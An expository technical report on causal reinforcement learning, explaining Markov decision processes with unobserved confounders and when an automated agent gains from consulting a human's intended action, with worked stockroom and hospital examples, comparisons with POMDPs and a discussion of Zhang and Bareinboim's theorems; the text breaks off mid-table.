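# When an agent should defer to a human: counterfactual reasoning in Markov decision processes with unobserved confounders

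## Background: repeated decisions, causal models and hidden causes

A Markov decision process with unobserved confounders (MDPUC) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which an unrecorded factor affects both what a person chooses and how the choice turns out. Research on MDPUCs combines causal inference, the study of what interventions bring about, with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from rewards how to act. The practical question is whether an agent that takes over a person's job should keep asking what that person would have done.

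*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a hospital as its example. A physician sees a patient at regular visits, measures the level of corticosteroid (a hormone), decides whether to give a drug, and then records a health score. The hospital wants to automate the decision, and its agent has learned the treatment model completely, so more data would add nothing. But privacy rules prevent the agent from seeing the patient's mood and wealth. Both affect the patient's health, and the physician sees both and lets them influence her decision.

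In the simulation, the agent working alone did about as well as picking treatments at random. An agent that was given the physician's intended decision before choosing did much better, even though the physician's own decisions were worse than random. Her intention depends on the patient's mood and wealth, so it gives the agent information about them, which the agent can use well even if she does not. Making this precise requires a theory of repeated decisions and a theory of causes.

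### Markov decision processes

Zhang and Bareinboim (2016), in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, start from the standard definition of a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set X of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, x, s') is the probability that action x in state s leads to state s' at the next step, and R(s, x) is the expected immediate reward. In the hospital example, the states are a low and a high corticosteroid level, the actions are giving the drug and withholding it, and the reward is the health score, 1 for healthy and 0 for not. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state summarises all of the past that matters, so once the agent knows today's level, last month's level and treatment add nothing to its forecast.

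A policy π assigns an action to each state, or a set of probabilities over actions if the agent randomises. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards over time, usually with discounting. A reward k steps away then counts γ^k times as much as a reward now, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. In the hospital example γ is 0.99, so a good score a hundred visits away counts about 37 per cent as much as a good score today. The value V_π(s) is the expected discounted total reward if the agent starts in state s and always follows π.

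The Bellman equation breaks this endless sum into two pieces. The value of a state equals the reward expected now plus γ times the average value of the state that comes next:

V_π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s, π(s), s') V_π(s')

Under the best policy the agent takes, in each state, whichever action makes the right-hand side largest:

V(s) = max_x { R(s, x) + γ Σ_{s'} T(s, x, s') V(s') }

The expression in braces is called Q(s, x), and it is the value of doing x now and acting as well as possible afterwards. A computer can solve the second equation by starting with any guess for V, calculating the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the true values.

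The discussion so far assumes that T and R are known. An analyst could estimate them by counting outcomes in the hospital's records, or by running a trial that assigns treatments at random. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) point out that a single pair of T and R describes only one way of interacting with the world, either watching or intervening. They add that when there are hidden causes, watching and intervening can give different tables for the same system. Distinguishing the two requires a model that also describes how the original decision-maker chooses.

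### Structural causal models and hidden confounders

A structural causal model (SCM) has a set U of hidden inputs, a set V of variables inside the model, one equation for each variable in V, and a probability distribution P(u) over the hidden inputs. Each equation has the form

v ← f(causes of v inside the model, hidden inputs to v)

with an arrow in place of an equals sign because the equation runs one way only: the right-hand side produces the left. All the chance in the model sits in the hidden inputs. Fix their values and every other variable follows.

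Pearl (2010), in *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, describes these models as a generalisation of the equations that economists and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s. *Causal Inference* (2025) presents structural equation models alongside other frameworks, namely potential outcomes and directed acyclic graphs (diagrams whose arrows never form a loop). In any of these frameworks, causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. An SCM at least expresses these assumptions as equations, so critics can identify them.

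Every SCM has a causal diagram, a graph with an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation. A hidden input that appears in the equations of two variables is a hidden confounder of the two, called an "unobserved confounder" in the literature. Diagrams show it as a dashed two-headed arrow between the two variables, or as an open circle with an arrow to each.

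Bareinboim and colleagues have an example small enough to check by hand. Each day a shop's stock S is either full (1) or empty (0), the manager orders goods (X = 1) or does not (X = 0), and the day ends in profit (Y = 1) or no profit (Y = 0). The equations use the symbol ⊕, "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of the values it joins are 1, and 0 otherwise:

X ← S ⊕ U1

Y ← S ⊕ X ⊕ U1 ⊕ U3

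U1 is an operating error, equal to 1 with probability 0.9, and U3 is a swing in prices, equal to 1 with probability 0.1. A third hidden input, U2, represents demand. U1 and U2 both help determine the next day's stock. It would be odd for a stockroom to have an operating error nine days in ten, and the story fits the equations loosely in other ways too. The important feature is that U1 affects both the manager's choice and the profit, and nobody records it.

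On a day with empty stock, the manager's equation reduces to X ← U1 and the profit equation to Y ← X ⊕ U1 ⊕ U3. Because X always equals U1, the two cancel, leaving Y = U3. The manager therefore makes a profit on one such day in ten, whether X is 0 or 1.

An intervention, do(x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations and the distribution of the hidden inputs unchanged. The resulting model is called the submodel M_x. The potential response Y_x(u) is the value Y takes in M_x when the hidden inputs have the values u, that is, what Y would be in situation u had X been x. Suppose the stock is empty, U1 = 1 and U3 = 0. Without an intervention, the manager orders, and Y = 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0. On the same day under do(X = 0), Y = 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, which is a profit.

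### Seeing, doing and imagining

One SCM gives rise to three kinds of probability, and they can all differ.

P(y | x) is the probability of y among the cases in which X happened to be x. An analyst gets it from observations, for example by selecting the days in the shop's records with empty stock and no order. U1 was 0 on all of those days, because otherwise the manager would have ordered, so the profit equals U3 and the probability of a profit is 0.1.

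P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when an outsider sets X to x in every case. If the outsider imposes "no order" on all empty-stock days, X is no longer connected to U1, which is still 1 with probability 0.9. A profit follows when exactly one of U1 and U3 is 1, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

P(Y_x = y | x') is the probability that Y would be y under action x, among cases where the person was going to do x'. This is called "imagining" because x may differ from the action the person really intended. When the stock is empty and the manager is about to order, U1 is certainly 1, and holding off would bring a profit if U3 is 0, which has probability 0.9.

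The probability of a profit on an empty-stock day, for both actions:

| Action | Seeing | Doing | Imagining, when the manager intends not to order | Imagining, when the manager intends to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order (X = 0) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Order (X = 1) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Someone with only the records would conclude that ordering and not ordering are equally bad, while someone who ran an experiment would find that not ordering is far better. Neither would notice that ordering is right on one in ten empty-stock days, and that these are exactly the days when the manager intends not to order.

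The columns hang together in a simple way. Where the intended and the imposed action agree, the intervention changes nothing, so imagining and seeing coincide. Doing is the average of imagining over the person's intentions, weighted by how often each one occurs:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_{x'} P(Y_x = y | x') P(x')

If there are states, every term is restricted to the same state. A randomised experiment therefore mixes two groups of days for which opposite actions are best. If U1 appeared in only one of the two equations, the manager's intention would give no information about the profit, and all the numbers in a row would be the same.

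Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe a hierarchy of three layers: associational, interventional and counterfactual. Whether aspirin will cure a headache is an interventional question, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache is a counterfactual one. They prove that, for almost all SCMs in a precise mathematical sense, data from one layer do not determine the answers at higher layers. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, also describe each level as requiring more detailed information than the one below. A short note, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, states that one can compute counterfactual expressions only if one knows the structural equations or properties of them.

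Unlike most counterfactuals, P(Y_x = y | x') can be estimated by experiment without knowing the model's equations. The person has not acted yet, so an experimenter can ask what they are about to do, record the answer, and then assign a different action. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) made this observation in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*. Without it, the last two columns of the table would be useless in practice, since no hospital will ever have the equations for a physician's mind.

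### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

For a designer who does know the model, Zhang and Bareinboim, in their 2022 paper, cite a theorem in Pearl's textbook *Causality* that gives a three-step procedure. The example here uses the procedure to find what would happen if the manager didn't order on a day when the stock is empty and the manager intends to order.

1. Update the hidden inputs. Use the state and the intended action to revise P(u) to P(u | s, x') by Bayes' rule. The manager's intention to order means that U1 = 1. Prices play no part in the manager's choice, so U3 is still 1 with probability 0.1.
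2. Change the equation. Replace X ← S ⊕ U1 with X ← 0.
3. Recompute. The profit equation becomes Y ← 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ U3, which gives 1 whenever U3 is 0, so the answer is 0.9.

In symbols, where 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false:

P(Y_x = y | s, x') = Σ_u 1{Y_x(u) = y} P(u | s, x')

Skipping the first step gives the "doing" probability, because the hidden inputs keep their original distribution. Skipping the second step gives the "seeing" probability for the action the person intended.

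The first step of the stockroom example is unusually easy, because the manager's intention reveals U1 exactly. Suppose instead that on one day in five, at random, the intention is reversed. If the stock is empty and the manager does not intend to order, U1 is now 1 with probability 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), about 0.69, whereas before it was certainly 0. The chance that not ordering brings a profit rises from 0.1 to about 0.65. Not ordering is then the better action whatever the manager intends. The intention is still informative, but knowing it no longer changes what the agent does.

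### Consulting, deferring and acting alone

The notation so far has quietly used two actions. The intended action, x', is what the human would do if nobody intervened; the papers also call it intuition, natural predilection or natural decision. The realised action, x, is the one that somebody finally carries out. (Readers who go to the sources should watch the prime: in parts of the 2026 introduction it marks the realised action.) Once an agent is in charge, the human's old equation produces only the intention, and the policy then settles the action:

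X' ← f_X(S, U)

X drawn from π(x | s, x')

Y ← f_Y(S, X, U)

The intention X' does not appear in the equation for Y, so it affects the reward only through what the agent does with it. It is useful as evidence about U.

An agent acts alone when its policy depends on the observed state or history but not on x'. The literature calls this an experimental policy. The MDP theory above still applies to such an agent. Zhang and Bareinboim proved in 2016 that, in a model with a fresh hidden input at each step, the Bellman equation holds despite hidden confounders as long as R and T are the "doing" versions.

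An agent consults when it takes the intended action x' as an input, which makes its policy a counterfactual one, π(x | s, x'). It defers when it carries out that action, so that x = x'. An agent that asks the manager and then does the opposite is consulting without deferring, and in the stockroom example this is the best policy. Deferring makes a profit on 10 per cent of days, and always reversing the manager makes one on 90 per cent. The best rule for acting alone makes a profit on 82 per cent of days. It orders when the stock is full and holds off when it is empty, which goes against common sense but works because U1 is usually 1. Bareinboim and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, and since the expected reward r is the same every day, the Bellman equation simplifies to V = r + 0.9V, or V = 10r. The values are therefore 1 for deferring, 8.2 for acting alone and 9 for reversing the manager.

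Acting alone and deferring are both special cases of consulting, because the agent can disregard x' or copy it. The best consulting policy therefore does at least as well as either, provided that asking has no drawbacks. In practice, asking takes somebody's time and makes the system only semi-autonomous, so Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) also defined a hybrid agent, which switches between consulting and acting alone under a limit on how often it may ask.

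Deferring also differs from imitation. An agent could learn from the records how often the manager orders at each stock level and order equally often, without knowing what the manager intends today. On empty-stock days it would order nine times in ten, but independently of U1, so it would make a profit on 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82, or about 24 per cent, of those days. That beats the manager's 10 per cent only because the manager's instincts are so bad. If the profit equation were reversed, so that the manager was right nine days in ten, the imitator would make a profit on about 76 per cent of them.

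### Where the idea came from

The line of work began with bandits, decision problems without states in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. In 2015, Bareinboim and colleagues used an invented casino to show that standard learning methods can miss a better strategy that takes account of the player's own inclination. They proposed choosing the action with the highest expected reward given that inclination, and called this rule the "regret decision criterion". In 2016, Zhang and Bareinboim extended the idea to MDPs, where an action also affects later states, and showed that standard algorithms still work if the pair of state and intention replaces the state. In both papers, the same agent formed the intention and made the decision. In the human-in-the-loop version, released as a technical report in 2020 and published in 2022,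 a human forms the intention and a machine with different senses makes the decision. The June 2026 text by Bareinboim and colleagues restates these results within a general theory of causal reinforcement learning and renames the rule the "counterfactual decision criterion". Bareinboim is an author of all four works, and their demonstrations are simulations with invented numbers. Anyone can check the theorems, but simulations cannot show how often real experts' intentions carry information that would improve decisions.

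## Drawing the causal diagram, and how it differs from a POMDP

Before collecting any data, a designer can draw a causal diagram over several time steps, showing which hidden factors might affect both the person's choice and its consequences, and what else those factors affect. Which planning methods will work depends on the diagram's structure, and critics can find most of the system's assumptions in it.

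### From two lists to a diagram

Drawing the diagram starts with two lists, one of everything the human sees when deciding and one of everything the agent will see in the same position. In the hospital example, the physician sees the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth, and the agent sees only the level. Everything the agent sees goes into the state S, even if the physician never looks at it. Anything that only the physician sees is a candidate for the hidden variable U, where "hidden" always means hidden from the agent. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that there is no single right way to divide a system into observed and unobserved parts, because each agent has its own sensors.

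Next, draw the state S_t, the action X_t, the reward Y_t and the hidden variable U_t for a few consecutive steps (the subscript t counts steps). At this stage the action is the human's own, with no agent in charge. Arrows run from the state to the action, and from the state and the action to the reward and the next state. Then ask four questions about each hidden variable:

1. Does it affect the human's action?
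2. Does it affect the reward?
3. Does it affect the next state?
4. Does its value at this step affect its value at the next?

A hidden variable confounds the action if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the second and third. The answer to the fourth question greatly affects how hard the planning problem is.

In the simulated hospital, mood and wealth affect the physician's decision and the health score, but not the next corticosteroid level. For example, a patient with a low level who gets no drug has a low level at the next visit with probability 0.9, whatever her mood and wealth. The simulation also redraws mood and wealth at every visit, with even odds. This is defensible for mood but not for wealth, since a patient who is poor in March will probably be poor in April. The designer of a real hospital system should therefore answer yes to the fourth question for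 wealth, which would lead to a different diagram from the published one.

An arrow means that one variable may affect another, and a missing arrow means that it does not, so all the diagram's assumptions are in the missing arrows. When in doubt, it is safer to include an arrow, because an unnecessary one does no harm but leaving out one that belongs can make every later calculation wrong. For example, the hospital diagram in Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) has arrows from mood and wealth to the next corticosteroid level, although they do not use these arrows in their numerical example.

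The same diagram can also describe different decision-makers. In their 2016 experiments, Zhang and Bareinboim simulate an "incapable" decision-maker, who does worse than chance, and a "capable" one, whose own choices are already the best available. The diagram shows that the intention may be informative in both cases, but it takes numbers to tell whether to copy the person or do the opposite.

### The diagrams in the literature

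An MDPUC is a structural causal model with these equations at every step:

X_t ← f_X(S_t, U_t)

Y_t ← f_Y(S_t, X_t, U_t)

S_{t+1} ← f_S(S_t, X_t, U_t)

together with a discount factor γ and a distribution P(u) for the hidden variable. The functions stay the same from step to step, and each U_t is a fresh draw, independent of all the earlier ones. The formal definition leaves this independence to the diagram, which has no arrow from one hidden variable to the next, but the main results depend on it.

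Zhang and Bareinboim (2016) distinguish four cases. In the first, an unconfounded MDP, no hidden variable affects both the action and anything after it. In the second, only the effect of the action on the reward is confounded, as in the hospital example. In the third, only the transition to the next state is confounded. Their example is a government job-training centre, where an attendant notes whether an applicant's salary is above or below a threshold and accepts or rejects the applicant, and the government scores the decision. The attendant also considers the applicant's health and family circumstances but doesn't record them, and these affect the applicant's later salary but not the score. In the fourth and most general case, both the reward and the transition are confounded.

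The stockroom is an example of the fourth case because the operating error U1 also appears in the equation for the next day's stock, S_{t+1} ← (S_t ∨ X_t) ⊕ U1 ⊕ U2, where ∨ means "or".

Two larger models come from the 2022 paper. The MDPUC+ has two hidden inputs, both drawn anew at each step. One behaves like the hidden variable of an MDPUC, and the other affects the current state and the human's action. In the hospital, the second input might be a recent illness that raises today's corticosteroid reading and that the physician also notices.

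The dynamic structural causal model (dynamic SCM) drops the requirement of fresh draws. Its hidden variable has an equation of its own:

U_t ← f_U(S_{t−1}, X_{t−1}, U_{t−1}, ε_t)

where ε_t is independent noise. The hidden variable can therefore persist, drift, or respond to earlier treatment. The state equation may also include both the previous and the current value of U. Wealth belongs in a model of this kind, and so does an undiagnosed illness that the drug slowly makes worse.

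The answers to the four questions, plus one about the current state, pick out the model:

| Diagram | Affects the action | Affects the reward | Affects the next state | Affects the current state | Affects its own next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded MDP | no | possibly | possibly | no | no |
| MDPUC, reward confounded | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| MDPUC, transition confounded | yes | no | yes | no | no |
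| MDPUC, both confounded | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| MDPUC+, first hidden input | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| MDPUC+, second hidden input | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Dynamic SCM | yes | yes | yes | possibly | yes |

Each model is a special case of the dynamic SCM, so a designer who cannot justify the assumptions of a simpler model can always use the dynamic SCM, though planning with it is much harder.

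### Why the current state is enough for an agent acting alone

In an MDPUC, an agent that follows an experimental policy needs to remember only the current state, even though hidden confounders affect every step. Once the agent has observed S_{t+1}, all later rewards depend on that state, later actions and later confounders. The agent chooses those actions from the later states, and the later confounders are independent of everything that has already happened. The confounder at time t affects the future only through S_{t+1}, which the agent can see.

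Zhang and Bareinboim's Lemma 1 of 2016 states this formally. Suppose the agent carries out x_t now and follows policy π from the next step on. For any later step t + k,

P(Y_{t+k} = y | s_t, s_{t+1}; do(x_t), then do(π)) = P(Y_{t+k} = y | s_{t+1}; do(π))

The right-hand side no longer contains the earlier state and action. The proof sorts the observed variables into groups whose members share hidden causes. In an MDPUC, each group consists of one step's action, its reward and the state that follows: {X_1, Y_1, S_2}, {X_2, Y_2, S_3} and so on, with the first state in a group of its own. Different groups have independent hidden causes, so their probabilities multiply once the direct causes of every variable have fixed values.

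Their Theorem 1 is the Bellman equation with the "doing" versions of R and T. It follows because future value depends only on the next state. In counterfactual notation, these versions are E[Y_x | s] for R and P(S'_x = s' | s) for T, where S'_x is the next state under do(x).

In 2022, Zhang and Bareinboim turned the lemma into a test for any environment, called the experimental Markov property. An environment has this property if, after any sequence of interventions, the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state depend on the history only through the current state and the latest action. An agent acting alone in such an environment faces an ordinary MDP, so some fixed rule from states to actions does as well as any policy that uses memory.

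The MDPUC+ also has the experimental Markov property, but only because its second hidden input does not affect the reward. Suppose instead that today's state is yesterday's state with a random flip, S_t ← S_{t−1} ⊕ U_t, and that the reward equals the flip, Y_t ← U_t. Memory is then useful, because an agent can tell whether a flip occurred by comparing today's state with yesterday's, but not from today's state alone. A designer should not assume the experimental Markov property when a hidden variable affects both the current measurement and the current reward.

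The property concerns memory, and it gives no reason to trust the records. Wang, Yang and Wang, in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2021), write out the two transition probabilities side by side. With ν(x | s, u) for the probability that the human chooses x, and sums over the values of the hidden variable, they are:

P(s' | s, x) = Σ_u P(s' | s, x, u) ν(x | s, u) P(u | s) / Σ_u ν(x | s, u) P(u | s)

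P(s' | s, do(x)) = Σ_u P(s' | s, x, u) P(u | s)

An experiment weights each kind of case by how often it occurs. The records also weight it by how often the human chose x in it. If the human's choice does not depend on u, ν cancels and the formulas agree.

At the job-training centre, the records and an experiment give different probabilities for the same transition. For applicants with salary status 0 who receive decision 0, the probability of having status 0 again next time is 0.7, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8, depending on which of four combinations of health and family circumstances they have. The attendant takes decision 0 only for the second and third combinations. If all four are equally common, the records give a probability of (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3, while an experiment gives the average of all four, 0.525. In the stockroom, after a day with empty stock and no order, the chance of full stock the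 next day is 0.1 in the records and 0.82 in an experiment, the same values as for the chance of a profit.

The attendant's records would pass a test for the Markov property. Given the current status and decision, older entries would not improve a forecast of the next status, because the hidden draws are fresh at each step in the records too. The forecasts would also be accurate as long as the attendant stayed in charge.

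### What a POMDP leaves out

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of an agent that cannot see everything. It consists of states, actions, observations, a transition function, a reward function and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Because the agent never sees the state itself, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state given its observations and actions so far, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The belief can serve as the state of a larger MDP, so the Bellman equation applies in principle, though solving it exactly usually takes too much computation.

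None of these six components describes how another decision-maker chooses. Two hospitals could have identical patients, drugs and sensors, but in one the physician lets mood and wealth influence her decision, and in the other she tosses a coin. For an agent that sees only corticosteroid levels, both hospitals are the same POMDP. Yet asking the first physician may be very valuable, while asking the second is useless. The hospitals' past records would also differ in what they reveal about the treatment. An SCM distinguishes the two hospitals because it gives the physician's decision its own equation.

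Hidden state does not imply confounding either. Suppose the physician works remotely and sees only the laboratory result. Mood and wealth still affect the patient's health, and the agent still cannot see them. But the physician's intention now carries no information about them, so they are not confounders.

The two models also differ in how useful past observations are. In a typical POMDP, a history of observations gradually reveals the hidden state, so an agent can compensate for poor sensors by collecting more observations. A memoryless confounder is drawn anew at each step, so earlier observations don't help predict it. At the start of each visit to the simulated hospital, each combination of mood and wealth has probability one quarter, regardless of what happened on earlier visits. The health score provides evidence about the current mood, but only after the decision, and the mood is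 drawn again for the next visit. This is why a planner using POMDP methods did no better in the 2022 simulation than one using plain MDP methods. The physician's intention is the only evidence about the current hidden variable available before the decision.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the hidden state as a modelling problem in a POMDP and an identification problem in a confounded MDP. The designer of a POMDP agent acknowledges that information is missing and plans around it. In a confounded MDP, the data may not determine the right answer, and standard estimators give biased results without warning, which economists will recognise as omitted-variable bias. The contrast is helpful, but it fits an analyst working from records better than the hospital's agent, which has nothing left to estimate.

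### Are the two models "orthogonal"?

In 2016, Zhang and Bareinboim wrote that POMDPs and MDPUCs "cover orthogonal dimensions of the modeling space", because partial observability does not imply confounding and because the Markov property holds in MDPUCs but "is clearly violated in POMDPs". Six years later they introduced the dynamic SCM as "a direct translation of POMDP formalism to causal language", with the pair (S, U) as the underlying state and S as the observation. The MDPUC is a special case of the dynamic SCM, so the two statements are hard to reconcile if "orthogonal" means that the models describe different environments.

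In fact they do not.

*Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* (Azizi, Boeken and colleagues, 2024) defines a POMDP whose state has two parts, an observation and a hidden confounder drawn afresh at each step. The paper proves that the observations alone form an MDP, whose reward and transition functions are averages over the confounder. This model is an MDPUC under another name, and it is also a POMDP, so the second of the 2016 reasons holds for POMDPs in general but not for all of them.

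The first reason still holds, because a POMDP specifies what is hidden from the agent but not whether it affects someone else's choice. The 2022 "translation" adds an equation for the human's action, which the original lacks. A dynamic SCM without that equation is a POMDP. Even with the equation, the designer can treat the human's intention as another observation, which makes the consulting agent's problem a POMDP again. POMDP methods can therefore handle a hidden confounder if the observations include that intention.

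The economics survey and *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) arrange the possibilities in a grid of four: MDP, POMDP, confounded MDP, and POMDP with confounding. The 2026 paper draws the four diagrams side by side. In this scheme a confounded MDP counts as fully observed even though it has a hidden variable, which makes sense only if the confounder is not part of the state. That convention is reasonable for a memoryless confounder, because a state is meant to carry information forward and a memoryless variable carries none. It does not suit a confounder like a patient's wealth, which persists from one step to the next.

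### Other names for similar models

Other research groups have modeled the same situation, mostly to learn from past records, and the models' names do not reliably indicate their assumptions.

The "confounded MDP" of Wang and colleagues has a fixed number of steps, and the distribution of its hidden variable depends on the current state. For example, mood might be worse when the corticosteroid level is high. This dependence adds little generality over an MDPUC, because the state already appears in every equation that contains the confounder. One can therefore rewrite the confounder as a function of the state and an independent draw, and the result has the form of an MDPUC. The paper also gives separate diagrams for the records and for the agent's own interventions. The diagram for interventions has no arrow from the confounder to the action.

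Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, start from a POMDP in which the person who produced the records saw the hidden state, while the new policy can use only the observed history. Their "decoupled POMDP" splits the state into an observed and a hidden process, linked at each step, and adds a noisy reading that depends only on the hidden part. They note that it is exactly as expressive as an ordinary POMDP. In this report's terms, it is close to a dynamic SCM with an extra sensor. Their method for ordinary POMDPs uses past and future observations as two views of the hidden state, and they point out that it fails when hidden states are independent from one step to the next. Planning is hard with a lasting confounder and easy with a memoryless one, but this method cannot learn from records when the confounder is memoryless.

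Abbreviations cause further confusion. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CMDP for a confounded MDP, but Wang and colleagues use it for a contextual MDP. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) has a "C-MDP" whose next hidden context depends on the current context, state and action, so it belongs with the dynamic SCM. The paper also uses X for the state and U for the action, so readers who assume the notation of the MDPUC papers will misread its equations. It is safer to classify a model by the equation that produces the hidden variable's next value than by its name.

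### Common drawing errors

Most mistakes leave some trace in the data, though a designer may need a randomised trial to see it.

- Drawing the system as it will look once the agent is in charge, with no arrow from the hidden variable to the action. The habit comes from standard MDP models, which, as *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, take the viewpoint of a learner who can intervene and so assume confounding away. The error shows when records and a trial disagree about the same action in the same state, like the 0.3 and 0.525 of the training centre.
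- Treating a lasting factor as memoryless. If wealth persists, last month's health score will help to predict this month's in a randomised trial, even among patients with the same corticosteroid level and treatment. In an MDPUC it would not.
- Forgetting that the human has a memory. A physician who remembers that the last dose went badly may hesitate to repeat it. Last month's score then predicts her intention, but in a trial it does not predict this month's score once the level and treatment are fixed. The remedy is to add the last score to the state.
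- Treating every hidden cause as a confounder. The stockroom's price swings, which the manager's choice ignores, are not one. A route from a hidden variable through the action to the outcome is not enough either, since anybody's reasons for acting have effects of that kind. Confounding needs a second route to the outcome that bypasses the action.
- Including in the state something that the agent learns too late, such as a corticosteroid level measured an hour after the drug. A policy based on it may look excellent in the records, but nobody can carry it out, because the measurement does not exist when the decision is due.
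- Using one node for the intended and the realised action. A database with a single "treatment" column has the same fault: it has no room for a visit at which the physician meant to give the drug and the agent withheld it.

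## Deciding whether the human's choice can be ignored

A designer can use a causal diagram to work out whether the agent needs the human's intention. A missing arrow can be enough to justify full automation. If the arrow is present, the answer depends on numbers, some of which never appear in ordinary records.

### Why consulting cannot hurt

In their 2022 paper, Zhang and Bareinboim define the two classes of policy by what the agent may look at before it acts. At step t, an agent acting alone knows every state so far and its own earlier actions. A consulting agent also knows every intended action, including today's:

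h_exp = (s_1, …, s_t; x_1, …, x_{t−1})

h_ctf = (s_1, …, s_t; x_1, …, x_{t−1}; x'_1, …, x'_t)

An experimental policy chooses the action from h_exp, and a counterfactual policy chooses it from h_ctf.

Corollary 6 of the 2022 paper states that in any dynamic SCM the best counterfactual policy is worth at least as much as the best experimental one. The proof uses the earlier point about consulting, that the agent can always disregard the human's intentions. The counterfactual policies therefore include every experimental policy, so the best of them cannot be worse. This argument doesn't depend on the human's competence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same reasoning to show that no signal has a negative value to a decision-maker who uses it optimally.

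The inequality compares averages over all intentions, so the agent's chance of a profit can still be below average after it hears a particular intention. In the version of the stockroom where chance reverses the manager's intention on one day in five, an agent acting alone makes a profit on 82 per cent of empty-stock days. If it hears that the manager does not intend to order, its best chance of a profit that day is only about 65 per cent. If the manager does intend to order, the chance is about 88 per cent. The lower chance comes from the day already being a poor one, not from asking.

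Corollary 6 also assumes that the agent knows the model and that asking the human changes nothing else. An agent that is still learning has to estimate separate values for each intention, so with little data, the extra input can make its decisions worse. *A Bayesian Framework* similarly warns that people may give an AI system's recommendation too much or too little weight.

### When a missing arrow settles the matter

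Theorem 7 of the 2022 paper gives a condition under which the two best values are equal. If no arrow runs from the hidden variables to the human's action, the agent can do without the human and lose nothing. The physician who works remotely and sees only the laboratory result is an example. The proof shows that an agent could fake her advice:

1. Take the best counterfactual policy and call its value V.
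2. Without the arrow, the physician's intention depends only on the observed state, and perhaps on some randomness of her own that affects nothing else. The agent sees the state too, so it can generate a fake intention by drawing from P(x' | s).
3. Let the agent feed the fake intention into the policy in place of the real one. It should keep a list of its earlier fakes, in case the policy looks back at them.
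4. Given what the agent has observed, the fake and the real intention have the same probabilities, and neither contains any further information about the hidden variables. The states, actions and rewards therefore have the same joint probabilities as before, and the value is still V.
5. The agent has consulted nobody, so it is following an experimental policy worth V. The best experimental policy is worth at least that much, and by Corollary 6 it cannot be worth more.

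The printed proof has two labels swapped. The formula for the value of the best counterfactual policy contains the experimental policy, and the formula for the experimental policy's value contains the counterfactual policy. Exchanging the labels corrects the proof.

The theorem requires that the human act only on what the agent can observe, and a designer can sometimes arrange this. *Triage Score* (2026) reports a randomised trial in Utah in which judges made the first decision about bail and release from paper files, without a live hearing. The researchers obtained the same files, so they could see everything a judge saw. The condition plausibly holds for an agent that reads all of those files. It fails for a risk score computed from a few fields, because the judge also sees the rest of the file. Live hearings are harder to reproduce. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial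 decisions, gives expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of what a judge may consider but an algorithm's data omit.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which a child-protection agency made the opposite choice, giving its algorithm only past history and leaving information about current concerns to the workers. It found that the combination worked well. By the logic of Corollary 6, withholding data cannot improve an agent that uses its inputs optimally, but the study suggests that workers use an algorithm better when they have information it lacks.

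An easy preliminary check is to see how well the recorded state predicts the human's decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, and found that small formulas based on court data capture most of the judges' decisions, although some cases remain unexplained and the judges sometimes differ substantially from each other. If a formula predicted every decision perfectly, the agent could compute the human's intention and would gain nothing by asking. If some decisions remain unexplained, asking might help, but those decisions might reflect only a judge's mood.

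### Why an arrow is not enough

Zhang and Bareinboim claim more than their theorem proves. They call human advice "indispensable" when there is an arrow from the hidden variables to the human's action, and in a summary table they mark the agent acting alone as suboptimal in every model that has the arrow. But Theorem 7 shows only that a gain requires the arrow, and the arrow can be present without a gain. They were more careful in their 2016 paper, where they said only that the two values are not always equal when there are hidden confounders.

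For a single decision in state s, the gain from hearing the intention is

gain(s) = Σ_{x'} P(x' | s) max_x E[Y_x | s, x'] − max_x E[Y_x | s]

The first term is the expected reward of an agent that hears the intention and then picks the best action. The second belongs to an agent that must pick one action for all intentions. Call that action x*. Its expected reward is an average over intentions, so the formula becomes

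gain(s) = Σ_{x'} P(x' | s) { max_x E[Y_x | s, x'] − E[Y_{x*} | s, x'] }

No term in this sum is negative, so the gain is zero exactly when x* is the best action for every intention that occurs, and positive when no single action is best for all of them.

Two invented hospitals show the difference. In both, the corticosteroid level is the same at every visit, and the physician intends to give the drug at half the visits. The table shows the probability of a healthy score.

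| Hospital | Physician's intention | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
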